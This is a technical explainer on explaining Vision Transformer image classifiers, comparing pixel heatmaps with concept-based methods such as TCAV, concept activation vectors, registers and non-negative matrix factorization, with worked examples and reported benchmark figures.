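# Concept-based explanations for Vision Transformers as an alternative to pixel heatmaps

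## What a heatmap of a Vision Transformer shows and what it leaves out

A Vision Transformer (ViT) is a neural network for images, with a design adapted from language models. It cuts a picture into square patches, turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers), and updates the vectors through a stack of layers. A classifier then labels the whole image. ViTs are now a standard tool for image recognition, but as with other deep networks, their output includes no explanation of the label. The most common attempt at an explanation is a heatmap, or saliency map, which is an image overlay that scores each region by its influence on the prediction.

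Concept-based explanations are an alternative to heatmaps that describe the activations, the numbers inside the network, in terms of visual properties a person could name, such as "striped", "beak" or "snow". They may be better than heatmaps, but only if the network really computes with those properties and people understand the network better when told about them. The reason to try them is that heatmaps discard information. The easiest way to see what is lost is to follow one image through the network.

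### One image through a ViT-B/16

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the ViT in several sizes. ViT-B/16, the "Base" size with patches 16 pixels wide, has 12 layers and 86 million parameters and is still often used to test explanation methods.

The model cuts a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels into a grid of 14 × 14 patches, or 196 patches. Each patch has 16 × 16 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 768 numbers. A learned linear map turns these into a patch token, which also has 768 numbers. (The two figures match by coincidence; ViT-Large makes 1,024 numbers out of the same patch.) The model adds a position embedding to each token, a learned vector that marks the patch's place in the sequence. It also puts a vector called the CLS token (short for "classification") at the front, which starts with the same learned value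 for every image. From here on, the model represents the image as a table of 197 rows and 768 columns.

Each layer updates the table in two steps:

$$z'_\ell = \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z_{\ell-1})) + z_{\ell-1}, \qquad z_\ell = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'_\ell)) + z'_\ell$$

Here $z_\ell$ is the table after layer $\ell$, and LN is a normalisation that rescales every token. MSA stands for multi-head self-attention, the step in which tokens exchange information. Every token produces a query, a key and a value. The model compares one token's query with the keys of all 197 tokens, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and gives the token the weighted sum of the values:

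$$\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Each layer of ViT-B/16 does this in parallel in twelve attention heads, each with its own learned weights. The MLP is a small two-layer network that processes each token separately. The terms at the end of both equations are residual connections, so each layer adds to a token instead of overwriting it.

After layer 12, a linear layer called the classification head computes one score per class from the CLS token, or 1,000 scores for the ImageNet benchmark. The score for "goldfinch" is the dot product of the CLS token with a learned goldfinch vector, plus a constant. The head doesn't use the 196 patch tokens that come out of layer 12, so a patch affects the prediction only through the information attention has carried from it into the CLS token, directly or through other patches. Some ViTs, such as Swin and PVT, have no CLS token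 and average the patch tokens instead.

### How the heatmaps come about

The heatmap that takes the least computation shows the last layer's attention weights from the CLS token to the 196 patches, which the model has already computed. Attention rollout uses the attention weights from every layer. It adds an identity matrix to each layer's 197 by 197 table of weights, to represent the residual connection, and multiplies the twelve resulting tables together. The CLS row of the product estimates how much of each patch reached the CLS token.

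Rollout averages the twelve heads before it multiplies. Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (*There is More to Attention*, 2025) argue that this lets flat, uninformative heads dilute the strong ones. Their method multiplies each head's tables separately, keeps only the entries that lie a set number of standard deviations above that head's mean, and combines what is left. Neither method uses the class scores, so a photograph of a dog beside a cat gets the same map for "dog" as for "cat". To make a class-specific map, Ayyar and colleagues first multiply the attention weights by gradients.

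A gradient gives the rate at which the class score changes when some internal number changes slightly, and a large family of heatmaps starts there. A current example is BiCAM, which Su and Luo (2026) present in *What Helps—and What Hurts*. In a given layer, patch $i$ receives the score

$$m_i = \sum_h \alpha_{h,i}\,(v_{h,i} \cdot w_h)$$

where $h$ runs over the heads, $\alpha_{h,i}$ is the attention from the CLS token to the patch, $v_{h,i}$ is the patch's value vector, and $w_h$ is the gradient of the class score with respect to that head's output for the CLS token. A patch scores high if the CLS token takes a lot from it and if what it takes pushes the class score up. Su and Luo add up the last eight layers, arrange the 196 sums in a 14 by 14 grid and enlarge the grid to the size of the photograph. They also keep the negative values, which older methods clip. On a picture with an elephant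 and a zebra, the query "tusker" marks the elephant as evidence for the class and the zebra as evidence against it, and the query "zebra" reverses the colours. A related technique, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), starts from the class score and distributes it backwards through the layers by fixed rules until every pixel has a share.

Perturbation-based methods hide patches and record how the score changes, without using the model's internals. Because a patch's effect can depend on which others are visible, the more careful version estimates each patch's Shapley value. This measure from game theory is the average change in the score when that patch is added to the visible ones, taken over all possible orders of adding patches. Trying every combination of 196 patches is infeasible, so ViT-Shapley trains a second network to estimate the values. Su and Luo reported a training time of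 19 hours per dataset and left the method out of their 1,000-class comparison because it did not scale.

A ViT has no single, standard heatmap. In *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM or a close relative to ViTs. Grad-CAM is a gradient method for convolutional networks and needs a stack of spatial feature maps, which a ViT lacks. Wall and colleagues list six places in a transformer block that could supply a replacement, each of which gives the heatmap a different mathematical meaning. Most of the papers do not fully specify how they adapted the method. In *HiLRP*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) tested 14 heatmap methods on 10 architectures and found that no earlier method stayed reliable across ViT families. They have an interest in that result because they propose their own method, but the review of 175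 papers makes it easy to believe.

### Where, but not what

Even if a heatmap correctly highlights a bird's head as the region that determined the model's prediction, it doesn't show whether the model responded to a red crown, a curved beak, or the shape of the head.

Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, examine a photograph that a network labels "Northern Flicker", a woodpecker. The heatmap marks the head, especially the black eye and a red stripe. It doesn't show whether colour or shape mattered, or how much the head mattered compared with the plumage. The heatmaps for their bird classifier almost always highlighted the head or upper body, whatever the species, so they hardly distinguish one bird from another. When Achtibat and colleagues split the same relevance by internal channel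 and looked up which training images drove each channel, the largest contribution came from a dotted texture on the bird's torso, whereas a person who saw only the heatmap would have attributed the label to the head. They acknowledge that the names "dots" and "red spot" are their own interpretation of those training images.

People can misjudge why a classifier finds two image patches similar, even when the reason looks obvious. Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, studied a classifier that explains its predictions by showing similar patches from training images. A person would take one of these patches, from a Spotted Catbird, to mean "something green". Nauta and colleagues altered hue, texture, shape, contrast and saturation one at a time and measured how far the classifier's similarity score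 fell. The score depended on texture, contrast and shape, but not on hue.

Both teams used convolutional networks, but the argument also applies to ViTs. At each layer the model holds 768 numbers per patch, or 150,528 for the whole grid, while the heatmap has only 196. The direction of a patch's token, meaning the pattern across its 768 numbers, encodes what the model has recognised there. The heatmap keeps a single number for how much the patch contributed. If the same patch contributed both redness and roundness, the heatmap adds the two together. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja) makes the same criticism of pixel heatmaps in general, that they indicate location but leave out the semantics.

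### A patch token need not describe its own patch

Even the locations in a ViT heatmap are less reliable than the overlay suggests. A heatmap puts the score of token 57 on top of patch 57. This is correct at the input, but after several rounds of attention, token 57 holds a mixture of information from across the image, and nothing in the architecture guarantees that patch 57 still dominates it. The 14 by 14 grid is a display format, as Wall and colleagues stress, and is not evidence that the model keeps its information in that layout.

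*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) reports bright specks in the attention maps of DINOv2, a ViT from Meta that learns from images without labels. The specks often appeared on empty background. They belonged to patch tokens whose vectors had about ten times the usual length, or norm. In the largest DINOv2 model, about 2 per cent of tokens were like this. They emerged around layer 15 of 40, on patches that closely resembled their neighbours.

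To find out what these tokens contain, Darcet and colleagues trained simple linear models on single tokens. The linear models could recover a patch's position in the image 41.7 per cent of the time from a normal token, but only 22.8 per cent of the time from a high-norm token. High-norm tokens were better for classifying the whole image. On a benchmark of aircraft types, accuracy was 79.1 per cent with one high-norm token and 17.1 per cent with one randomly chosen normal token, compared with 87.3 per cent with the CLS token. A linear model can therefore identify an aircraft from a token over blank sky. The advantage was much smaller on ImageNet, at 69.0 against 65.8 per cent. Darcet and colleagues conclude that the model takes patches that contain little information and uses their tokens to store global information. Lack of space is a plausible reason, since a single CLS token makes up only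 1/197 of the model's capacity (*Thicker and Quicker*, 2025).

They give the model dedicated storage by adding a few learnable tokens, called registers, to the input and discarding them at the output. This removes the high-norm patch tokens. A method that finds objects from DINOv2's patch tokens then improves from 35.3 to 55.4 on the VOC 2007 benchmark, although the same method gets slightly worse with OpenCLIP, a ViT that learns from captions. Retraining may not be necessary. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traces the high norms to a small set of neurons and redirects them to an extra token at test time.

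Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, later confirmed the main findings for the largest DINOv2 and examined the role of model size more closely. Darcet and colleagues had seen high-norm tokens in only the three largest DINOv2 models, but OpenCLIP and DeiT-III, a ViT trained on labelled images, already had them at the Base size. Baxevanakis and colleagues also saw them in the Small DeiT-III, and the Base OpenCLIP had at least as many as the far larger Huge version, so size alone does not determine whether they appear. The researchers also found bright specks in DINOv2-L's attention map over tokens of ordinary norm, so ordinary norms do not guarantee a clean heatmap.

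In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) checked whether the patch token most similar to the CLS token, the model's summary of the image, lies inside the box that annotators had drawn around the object. It did for 42.7 per cent of images in a ViT and 68.4 per cent in a ResNet, a convolutional network. Adding registers to the ViT did not help (41.5 per cent). Masking the half of the input patches most similar to the CLS token barely changed the accuracy of a ViT-B/16, but masking the least similar patches made it collapse.

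Their explanation is that global attention lets information about the object spread into the many background patches during training. In an experiment that lends this some support, restricting attention in a smaller ViT to local windows raised the share of hits from 50.1 to 59.8 per cent but lowered accuracy from 72.3 to 63.9. Rollout and BiCAM do not plot similarity to the CLS token, so the result does not refute their maps. It is more directly relevant to concept methods, many of which locate a concept in the image by finding patch tokens that resemble a given direction.

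### Terms for talking about concepts

Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision*, report that researchers use "concept" to mean a human-interpretable feature that matters to the decision, anything that ordinary language can describe, or a meaningful image region. A definition for ViTs also has to include how the model represents the concept. In a ViT, a concept is a recurring visual property, such as a part, texture, colour or scene, that the model represents by a direction or region of activation space, where each token is a point with 768 coordinates. People usually specify a concept with example images or a word, while the model's representation is usually a vector, and there is no guarantee that the two match.

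Every heatmap is a local explanation, meaning that it explains a single prediction. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour across many images, for instance that stripes raise the score for "zebra". Concepts can provide both kinds of explanation, since one can rank them for a single image or for a class.

A post-hoc method explains a trained model without changing it. The alternative is a model built to be interpretable, which computes its prediction from the explanation. Kumar and Ahuja hold that the question of whether the explanation is true does not arise for such models, but note that these models often predict less well.

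The central question for post-hoc methods is faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model computes. This differs from plausibility, the degree to which it agrees with human intuition. A map that highlights a bird can look right to a viewer even if the model relied on the branch. Ayyar and colleagues measured both properties on photographs of Mexican buildings, using recorded human gaze to assess plausibility. A transformer version of LRP did slightly better than rollout when they deleted the regions each map marked as important, but it agreed less with where people had looked. Rollout did clearly better when they inserted the marked regions instead, so two tests of faithfulness can rank the same methods differently.

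The same two tests exist for concepts. Concept deletion removes the top-ranked concepts and measures how the prediction falls, while concept insertion adds them and measures how it rises.

### Where the concepts come from

An investigator who already has a concept in mind, such as "striped", can train a linear classifier to separate the model's activations on images with stripes from those on images without. The direction the classifier learns is the concept activation vector (CAV) for "striped". This method needs labelled images and can only find concepts the investigator thought to look for.

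Decomposition works without labels. It collects activations from many images and searches for a concept dictionary, a set of directions whose weighted sums approximate all the activations. The main tools are non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) and sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The directions have no names, and some of them may not correspond to anything a person would recognise.

One can also build the concepts into the classifier. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) first scores a list of named concepts and then predicts the class from those scores alone. A prototype classifier compares the patches of a new image with learned vectors, each tied to patches from the training set.

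Most of these techniques were developed on convolutional networks. Lee and colleagues point out that nearly all methods for finding concepts in parts of an image assume that a concept appears in the activation at the same location as in the image, an assumption that fails in ViTs.

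## Concept activation vectors: testing a model for a concept chosen in advance

An investigator who suspects that a classifier identifies zebras by their stripes can test this directly with some pictures of stripes. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method for this called Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). It uses the pictures to find a direction in activation space, then measures how the zebra score responds to a small step in that direction. The model needs no retraining, and "striped" doesn't have to be one of its class labels. Kim and colleagues worked with convolutional networks. In a ViT, the investigator also has to choose which of the 197 tokens to take activations from, and this choice affects what the result means.

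### From example images to a score

The investigator collects images that show the concept, such as striped fabrics, and a second set of random photographs. In some of their experiments, Kim and colleagues used only about 30 concept images from a search engine. The investigator runs both sets through the network and records each image's activations $f_\ell(x)$ at a chosen layer $\ell$. A linear classifier then separates the two sets of activations. The CAV $v$ is the unit vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the concept images.

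The next step uses photographs of the class in question, here zebras. Let $g_{\ell,k}$ be the rest of the network, which computes the score of class $k$ from the activations at layer $\ell$. The sensitivity of the score to the concept is the directional derivative

$$S(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{g_{\ell,k}(f_\ell(x) + \epsilon v) - g_{\ell,k}(f_\ell(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla g_{\ell,k}(f_\ell(x)) \cdot v$$

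The dot product of the gradient with $v$ gives the score's rate of change along the concept direction. A positive value means that a slightly larger component along the "striped" direction would raise the zebra score for this photograph. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images $X_k$ for which this holds:

$$\mathrm{TCAV} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

Suppose five zebra photographs have derivatives of 0.3, −0.1, 0.2, 0.05 and −0.4. Three are positive, so the TCAV score is 3/5, or 0.6. The score uses only the signs, so it would still be 0.6 if the 0.05 were 500 or the −0.4 were −40. The mean derivative is 0.01, which suggests that stripes have almost no net effect, whereas 0.6 looks like mild support. Kim and colleagues note that one could use a measure that keeps the sizes. However, ignoring them prevents one photograph with an enormous gradient from dominating the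 result for the class.

The derivative also measures only how the zebra score responds to a very small step in the stripes direction. It doesn't measure how far the score would fall if the stripes disappeared, and it can be positive for an image with no stripes.

Some concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, are so similar that their CAVs nearly coincide. For these cases, Kim and colleagues propose relative CAVs, which use other concepts as the negative set. A relative CAV for stripes might come from a classifier that separates striped textures from dotted and meshed ones. Features that all three textures share, such as being close-ups of a flat pattern, no longer help the classifier, so they have less influence on the CAV's direction.

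Later methods make CAVs from text or use them as a classifier layer, but the score above is still the usual way to test an existing model with CAVs.

### Comparing the score with chance

A linear classifier returns a direction for any two sets of images, even if both are random, and that direction can get a high score by chance. If the gradients of most zebra photographs point roughly the same way, a random vector will have a positive dot product with nearly all of them or nearly none. A meaningless CAV could therefore score 0.95 on one run and 0.05 on the next. Only the average over many random directions is close to 0.5.

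Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with the same concept images and a new random set each time. A two-sided t-test then compares the mean score $\bar T$ with 0.5:

$$t = \frac{\bar T - 0.5}{s/\sqrt{n}}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the scores and $n$ the number of runs. They tighten the threshold for significance to allow for testing more than one hypothesis, and discard concepts that fail.

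Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, measure the chance level instead of assuming it. They train random CAVs on pairs of random image sets, compute their TCAV scores, and use Welch's t-test to compare the concept's scores (subscript $C$) with the random ones (subscript $R$):

$$t = \frac{\bar T_C - \bar T_R}{\sqrt{s_C^2/n_C + s_R^2/n_R}}$$

Nicolson and colleagues train 30 CAVs per concept and require $p < 0.01$. The random mean is usually very close to 0.5, so testing against either value will often give the same result, but testing against the random mean is safer at layers where the two differ. They also focus on CAVs whose classifier reaches at least 90 per cent accuracy on images it was not trained on. Conclusions about a concept such as stripes are poorly supported if the CAV cannot identify it in new images.

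Neither test covers the choice of concept images, which stay the same in every run. Passing means the score did not depend on a lucky draw of random photographs, but another investigator's striped pictures could still produce a different result. A concept can also pass without being important, since a mean score of 0.53 can easily be significant with several hundred runs.

### Which tokens, and which layer

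For a convolutional network, Kim and colleagues flatten the whole layer into one vector. The ViT equivalent concatenates all the tokens, which for ViT-B/16 gives a vector of 197 × 768, or 151,296 numbers. Each patch has its own coordinates in this vector, so the CAV can encode where in the image the concept appeared. If most of the example images have stripes in the centre, the CAV will partly represent "stripes in the centre". With so many coordinates and perhaps a hundred images, a linear classifier can separate almost any two training sets, so the accuracy check on new images is essential.

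The CLS token is a much smaller alternative, with 768 numbers, and the classification head takes it as input. But a CAV on the CLS token at layer 6 only covers information that has already reached that token. If evidence of stripes is still in the patch tokens and moves to the CLS token at layer 9, the derivative misses it. At the input, the CLS token is the same for every image, so a CAV can't be learned from it.

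A third possibility is to average the patch tokens, which also gives 768 numbers. The class score is a function of the separate tokens and not of their average, so the derivative needs a definition. A natural one is to shift every patch token by the same small amount $\epsilon v$, which shifts the average by $\epsilon v$ too. The derivative is then a sum over patches,

$$S(x) = \sum_i \left[\nabla g_{\ell,k}(f_\ell(x))\right]_i \cdot v$$

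where $[\cdot]_i$ picks out the part of the gradient that belongs to token $i$. Averaging discards most information about position, and it also dilutes small concepts. A beak that covers two of 196 patches contributes about one per cent of the average. Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), in *ConEx*, deal with this by averaging only the patches that overlap the concept. They report that this gives better CAVs than the CLS token, although they publish no figures for the comparison.

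Nicolson and colleagues avoid any layer followed only by linear operations, because the gradient of a class score there is the same for every image, so each CAV scores exactly 0 or 1. In a ViT, this rules out the input of the classification head. The patch tokens output by the last layer are even less useful if the head reads only the CLS token, because the class score's gradient with respect to them is zero.

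For convolutional networks, Nicolson and colleagues favour layers near the end, where most concepts are easier to separate. Elisha and colleagues found the same in a ResNet-50, but not in a ViT. They built CAVs for ViT-Base at layers 1, 6 and 12, and the average cosine similarity between each CAV and new examples of its concept was 0.49, 0.54 and 0.40, respectively. Layer 12 also scored worst on concept insertion and deletion. Practitioners who use late layers in a ViT, as they would in a convolutional network, will probably get poorer concept vectors.

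### Evidence that location still matters in a ViT

Nicolson and colleagues made Elements, a synthetic dataset, to study CAVs on a model whose correct behaviour is known. Each image contains four small shapes that vary in colour, texture and position. In one version, some classes depend on position, such as "striped triangles on the left". They fine-tuned a ViT-B/16 on this version and trained separate CAVs on images with stripes only on the left and only on the right. The two CAVs gave different TCAV scores for the same class, so a CAV in a ViT can represent a concept in a particular place. The scores varied substantially less than in a ResNet-50.

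Nicolson and colleagues call this result preliminary and don't specify which tokens they used. If they concatenated all tokens, we would expect some dependence on location. If they used the CLS token or an average, the result is more interesting, because it would mean that those 768 numbers encode the position of the stripes.

In a convolutional network, one can check for this problem by reshaping the CAV to match the layer's grid and plotting its length at each position. A CAV trained on images with stripes on the left has nearly all its length on the left. Nicolson and colleagues could not apply this check to the ViT. One can instead compare scores from concept images with different layouts, or flip the images at random before training the CAV, which removes a left-right or top-bottom bias from the examples.

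### Weighting the tokens by attention

Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, adapt TCAV to the architecture with a score they call T-TCAV. They train the linear classifier on the individual tokens, so the CAV has 768 numbers and applies to every token. Each token then gets its own derivative, which they multiply by the attention it receives from the CLS token:

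$$S_i(x) = \bar\alpha_i \left[\nabla g_{\ell,k}(f_\ell(x))\right]_i \cdot v$$

Here $\bar\alpha_i$ is the attention weight from the CLS token to token $i$, averaged over the heads. The mean of $S_i$ over all tokens replaces $S(x)$, and T-TCAV is again the share of class images for which this mean is positive. Without the attention weights, the mean would have the same sign as a plain sum over tokens.

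Attention weights can reverse an image's contribution to the score. For example, two tokens with derivatives of 0.3 and −0.1 have a sum of 0.2, so the image counts in favour of the concept. If the CLS token gives them attention weights of 0.1 and 0.9, the weighted sum is 0.03 − 0.09 = −0.06, and the image no longer counts in favour of the concept.

Eggen and colleagues base the weighting on two trends they observed. The CLS token attends almost evenly to all tokens in early layers and concentrates on a few in later layers. Sensitivity to the concept, by contrast, differs widely between tokens in early layers and becomes more uniform with depth. They suggest that attention spreads information about the concept, so that even tokens over unrelated patches come to carry it. In late layers the derivatives therefore do little to distinguish between tokens, and the attention weights restore some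 selectivity.

Attention may not be the right correction. The gradient with respect to a token already includes the token's effect on the class score through the layer's attention, so multiplying by the attention weight counts that effect twice. Eggen and colleagues tested the method on a ViT-B/16 with relative CAVs, 120 images per concept and 50 random draws of the negative set. They followed the protocol of Kim and colleagues and left it to others to develop metrics for concept explanations, so the case for the weighting rests mainly on the argument about information flow.

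T-TCAV also yields a value for each patch, which one could display as a map of concept sensitivity. The T-TCAV paper reports that in the later layers sensitivity has spread to tokens whose patches don't show the concept, which is a reason to distrust such a map there.

### ConEx: global scores, but no concept maps for ViTs

Concept maps already exist for convolutional networks. Visual-TCAV (De Santis et al., 2024) averages a CAV over all positions to get one weight per channel, then uses these weights to compute a weighted sum of the layer's feature maps. The map is bright where the activations resemble the concept. The user still has to choose the concept and collect the images.

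ConEx automates choosing the concepts and finding example images. The language model GPT-4o proposes visual attributes for each class, such as "floppy ears" for a golden retriever. GroundedSAM, a model that outlines whatever a text prompt names, then searches the photographs for each attribute. Elisha and colleagues drop attributes that turn up in fewer than 15 per cent of a class's images or whose outlines match too little of the object, which leaves 3,602 concepts for ImageNet. To get each CAV, they take the mean activation of 100 image segments with the concept and subtract the mean of 100 segments showing other concepts, instead of training a classifier.

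ConEx represents a segment in a ViT by running the whole photograph through the network and averaging the layer-6 tokens of the patches that overlap the segment. It keeps the other patches because Elisha and colleagues argue that removing them disturbs the attention pattern the model learned in training. Keeping them isolates the segment less well, since by layer 6 the tokens over a beak already contain information from the rest of the bird.

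Elisha and colleagues ran concept insertion and deletion on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, revealing or masking the concepts' image regions in order of importance. They included ACE, ICE and MCD, three older methods that find concepts automatically. Better methods score higher on insertion and lower on deletion.

| Method | ViT-Base, insertion | ViT-Base, deletion | ResNet-50, insertion | ResNet-50, deletion |
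|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 30.97 | 13.15 | 44.89 | 10.82 |
| ICE | 30.18 | 13.70 | 43.74 | 11.28 |
| MCD | 33.23 | 11.93 | 48.16 | 9.56 |
| ConEx | 35.33 | 10.35 | 51.20 | 8.74 |

ConEx does best on both models, but it leads MCD by about two points on the ViT. Every method loses at least 13 points of insertion from ResNet-50 to ViT-Base. The ranking could account for part of this loss, because the ViT tests used class-wide TCAV scores and most of the ResNet tests used importance scores for the individual image. It can't explain all of the loss, because ACE uses TCAV scores on both models and still drops by 14 points. Elisha and colleagues blame the difficulty of working with patch tokens, which is plausible, but the two networks differ in many other ways.

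They also report the similarity between a CAV and new segments with the same concept, which is 0.53 for ViT-Base and 0.68 for ResNet-50. ConEx also beats the older methods on this measure, but Elisha and colleagues designed it themselves, and it encodes the new segments the same way ConEx encodes its training segments, which gives ConEx an advantage.

For convolutional networks, ConEx also produces maps. It multiplies a concept map like Visual-TCAV's by a map of relevance to the class, so a region is highlighted only if the concept is present there and matters to the prediction. For ViTs, it produces only scores for whole classes, and Elisha and colleagues describe localization as an open problem. A beak or a car's logo can be smaller than a patch of 16 by 16 pixels or be split across several patches, and attention then mixes the tokens for those patches with others. Elisha and colleagues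 know of no method that reliably separates the contributions of two concepts in neighbouring patches, such as a yellow beak and a black eye.

Darcet and colleagues found that in DINOv2, a patch token over blank background can hold information about the whole image. Overlaying each token's dot product with the CAV on the photograph could therefore mark the concept "beak" on a patch of sky.

### Several concepts in one direction

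The label on a CAV is the investigator's description of the example images. If those images have something else in common, or if the model has learned that the labelled concept goes together with another property, the CAV will represent both. Nicolson and colleagues call this entanglement and demonstrate it with a version of Elements in which only triangles can be red. A convolutional network trained on these images had similar CAVs for "red" and "triangle". The TCAV score for "red" was high for the class "striped triangles", even though that class is defined only by texture and shape.

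They consider this score misleading because the network classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles correctly, whatever their colour. The network can therefore recognise these triangles without red, but red may still affect the class score, because every red shape in this dataset is a triangle and the network could have learned to use that. TCAV cannot distinguish this case from one where red has no effect, and most concepts in real photographs have similar correlations.

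In a harder case, Nicolson and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 that detects melanoma for features that dermatologists look for, such as irregular blood vessels. With random images as the negative set, the concept classifiers were only 50 to 65 per cent accurate. Using lesions that experts had labelled as lacking the feature raised this to between 60 and 75 per cent. The TCAV scores then looked sensible, since irregular features scored high for malignant lesions and the layers agreed for many concepts. But the CAV for "regular vascular structures" was more similar to the one for "irregular vascular structures" than to any other, probably because both had the same negative set and so both directions partly represented "has visible vessels". Nicolson and colleagues concluded that the scores could not be interpreted. Someone who checked only the scores and their significance would probably have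 accepted them, because they matched medical expectations.

The check that exposed the problem is easy to do. It computes the cosine similarity between all pairs of CAVs and compares the results with what the concepts mean. Opposite concepts should not have very similar CAVs. Relative CAVs can help with concepts that share unwanted features, provided the investigator knows what to put in the negative set. Kim and colleagues also suggest ranking unrelated images by their similarity to the CAV and looking at the top results. When they sorted pictures of stripes by a CAV for "CEO", the first three were pinstripes, so the direction contained something about suits or ties.

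### Layers that disagree

An investigator who tests "striped" at two layers may get contradictory answers. Nicolson and colleagues show mathematically why this is hard to avoid. Let $f$ be the part of the network between the two layers, and $v_1$ and $v_2$ the CAVs before and after it. The two would be equivalent if adding one had the same effect as adding the other for every image:

$$f(a + v_1) = f(a) + v_2$$

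This is possible only if $f$ is the sum of a linear function and a function that is periodic along $v_1$. A neural network is very unlikely to have that form. In practice, the two CAVs represent different aspects of the concept. For example, when Nicolson and colleagues generated images to match the CAV for "car" at successive layers of a ResNet-50, early layers produced boxy shapes and later layers produced recognisable parts of cars.

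The layers usually agreed. Across the combinations of 16 concepts and six ImageNet classes, about 14 per cent had at least a quarter of the ResNet-50's later layers scoring on the opposite side of the chance level from the rest. A single layer's result does not show whether the other layers agree with it. In the melanoma model, a ruler in the photograph appeared to favour a malignant diagnosis at one layer and to count against it at another, although classifier accuracy was almost equal at both. The recommended remedy is to test several layers and draw no conclusion where they conflict.

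Exact equivalence is no more likely in a ViT than in a ResNet, because the attention and MLP steps are far from linear. A ViT's residual connections might still improve consistency, and Eggen and colleagues treat all its layers as sharing one space. Nicolson and colleagues leave the effect of architecture on consistency to future experiments.

### Variance from the random images

A CAV changes with the choice of random photographs, even though they are meant to serve as a neutral background. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, warn that the same concept could score 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. They prove that, under mild conditions and for a fixed set of concept images, the variance of a CAV trained by logistic regression falls in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random images. Their experiments with images, text and tables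 agreed with this result, and a ViT-B/16 behaved much like the convolutional networks.

The variance of the TCAV score often falls at first and then levels off, however many random images one adds. Wenkmann and Garreau trace this to images whose derivative is close to zero. In the example with five zebras, a slight rotation of the CAV could turn the 0.05 into −0.02, and the score would drop from 3/5 to 2/5. The variance of the derivatives themselves shrinks as $1/N$, so the instability is another consequence of keeping only their signs. An average of the derivatives would not have this problem.

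Averaging the ordinary score over $s$ independent runs divides its variance by $s$. Splitting 2,000 random images into many modest sets and averaging the scores is better than training one CAV on all of them. If the direction itself matters, for instance because someone wants to add it to the activations to change the model's output, Wenkmann and Garreau instead recommend a single large random set and a simple difference of means. That method was at least as stable as logistic regression for the same computing time.

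More runs do not correct a poor choice of concept images. Wenkmann and Garreau cite work by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which different image collections for the same concept could produce CAVs with low cosine similarity. The practical answer is to repeat the test with concept images from a second source.

### Deliberate manipulation

Everything so far assumes that nobody is trying to influence the result. A CAV depends on the activations of a few dozen example images, and image classifiers can react strongly to pixel changes too small for a person to notice. Whoever supplies the images could in principle change the CAV's direction without visibly altering them. TCAV also uses gradients at a chosen layer, and the model's developer may be able to train the network so that its gradients along well-known concept directions look harmless while its predictions stay almost the same.

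One defence, proposed by Soni and colleagues in 2020, adds small adversarial perturbations to the concept images when training the concept classifier. According to Wenkmann and Garreau, this makes the resulting vectors more stable. It does not protect against a manipulated model. An auditor who wants to know whether a model relies on skin colour should at least collect the concept images independently, keep them from the developer, and test layers that the developer could not predict.

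## Matrix factorization: extracting concepts without labels, and why it transfers badly to transformers

TCAV can only test concepts someone thought of in advance. Matrix factorization finds a dictionary of concept directions in the activations, and a person then looks at example images to work out what each direction stands for.

*Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024), a doctoral thesis on vision models, splits concept extraction into two phases. Dictionary learning finds concept directions, and importance estimation then ranks them by their effect on the output. Fel argues that the ranking phase implicitly reuses heatmap methods, applying them to concepts instead of pixels. Either phase can cause problems with transformers.

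### ICE: each location is a data point

A convolutional layer turns an image into a grid of $h \times w$ locations with $c$ numbers at each, one per channel. *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery* (2018) stacks the locations of $n$ images into a table $A$ with $n \cdot h \cdot w$ rows and $c$ columns. The last grid of a ResNet-50 has 7 × 7 locations and 2,048 channels, so 100 images give 4,900 rows. The table does not record which image or location a row came from, and shuffling the rows would not change the result.

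ICE, one of the older methods in the ConEx comparison, factorizes the same kind of table, as *Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree* (2022) describes. It uses non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), which solves

$$\min_{U \ge 0,\; W \ge 0} \; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert A - UW^{\top} \rVert_F^2$$

The double bars with the subscript $F$ mean squaring every entry of the difference and adding up the squares. $W$ is the concept dictionary. Each of its $r$ columns is one concept, a vector with one entry per channel. $U$ holds the strengths, with one row per row of $A$ and one column per concept. The investigator chooses $r$, usually a few dozen at most.

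With two channels and the concepts (1, 0) and (0, 1), the activation (2, 3) is 2 × (1, 0) + 3 × (0, 1). The strengths are 2 and 3, and the error is zero.

Allowing only non-negative numbers makes the result readable. Concepts can only add to an activation, so they never cancel each other, and a strength of zero means the concept is absent. The constraint also tends to produce many exact zeros, which leaves fewer concepts to look at per image.

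To explain a new image, one keeps $W$ and solves only for the strengths $u$, again without allowing negative values:

$$\min_{u \ge 0} \; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert a - W u \rVert^2$$

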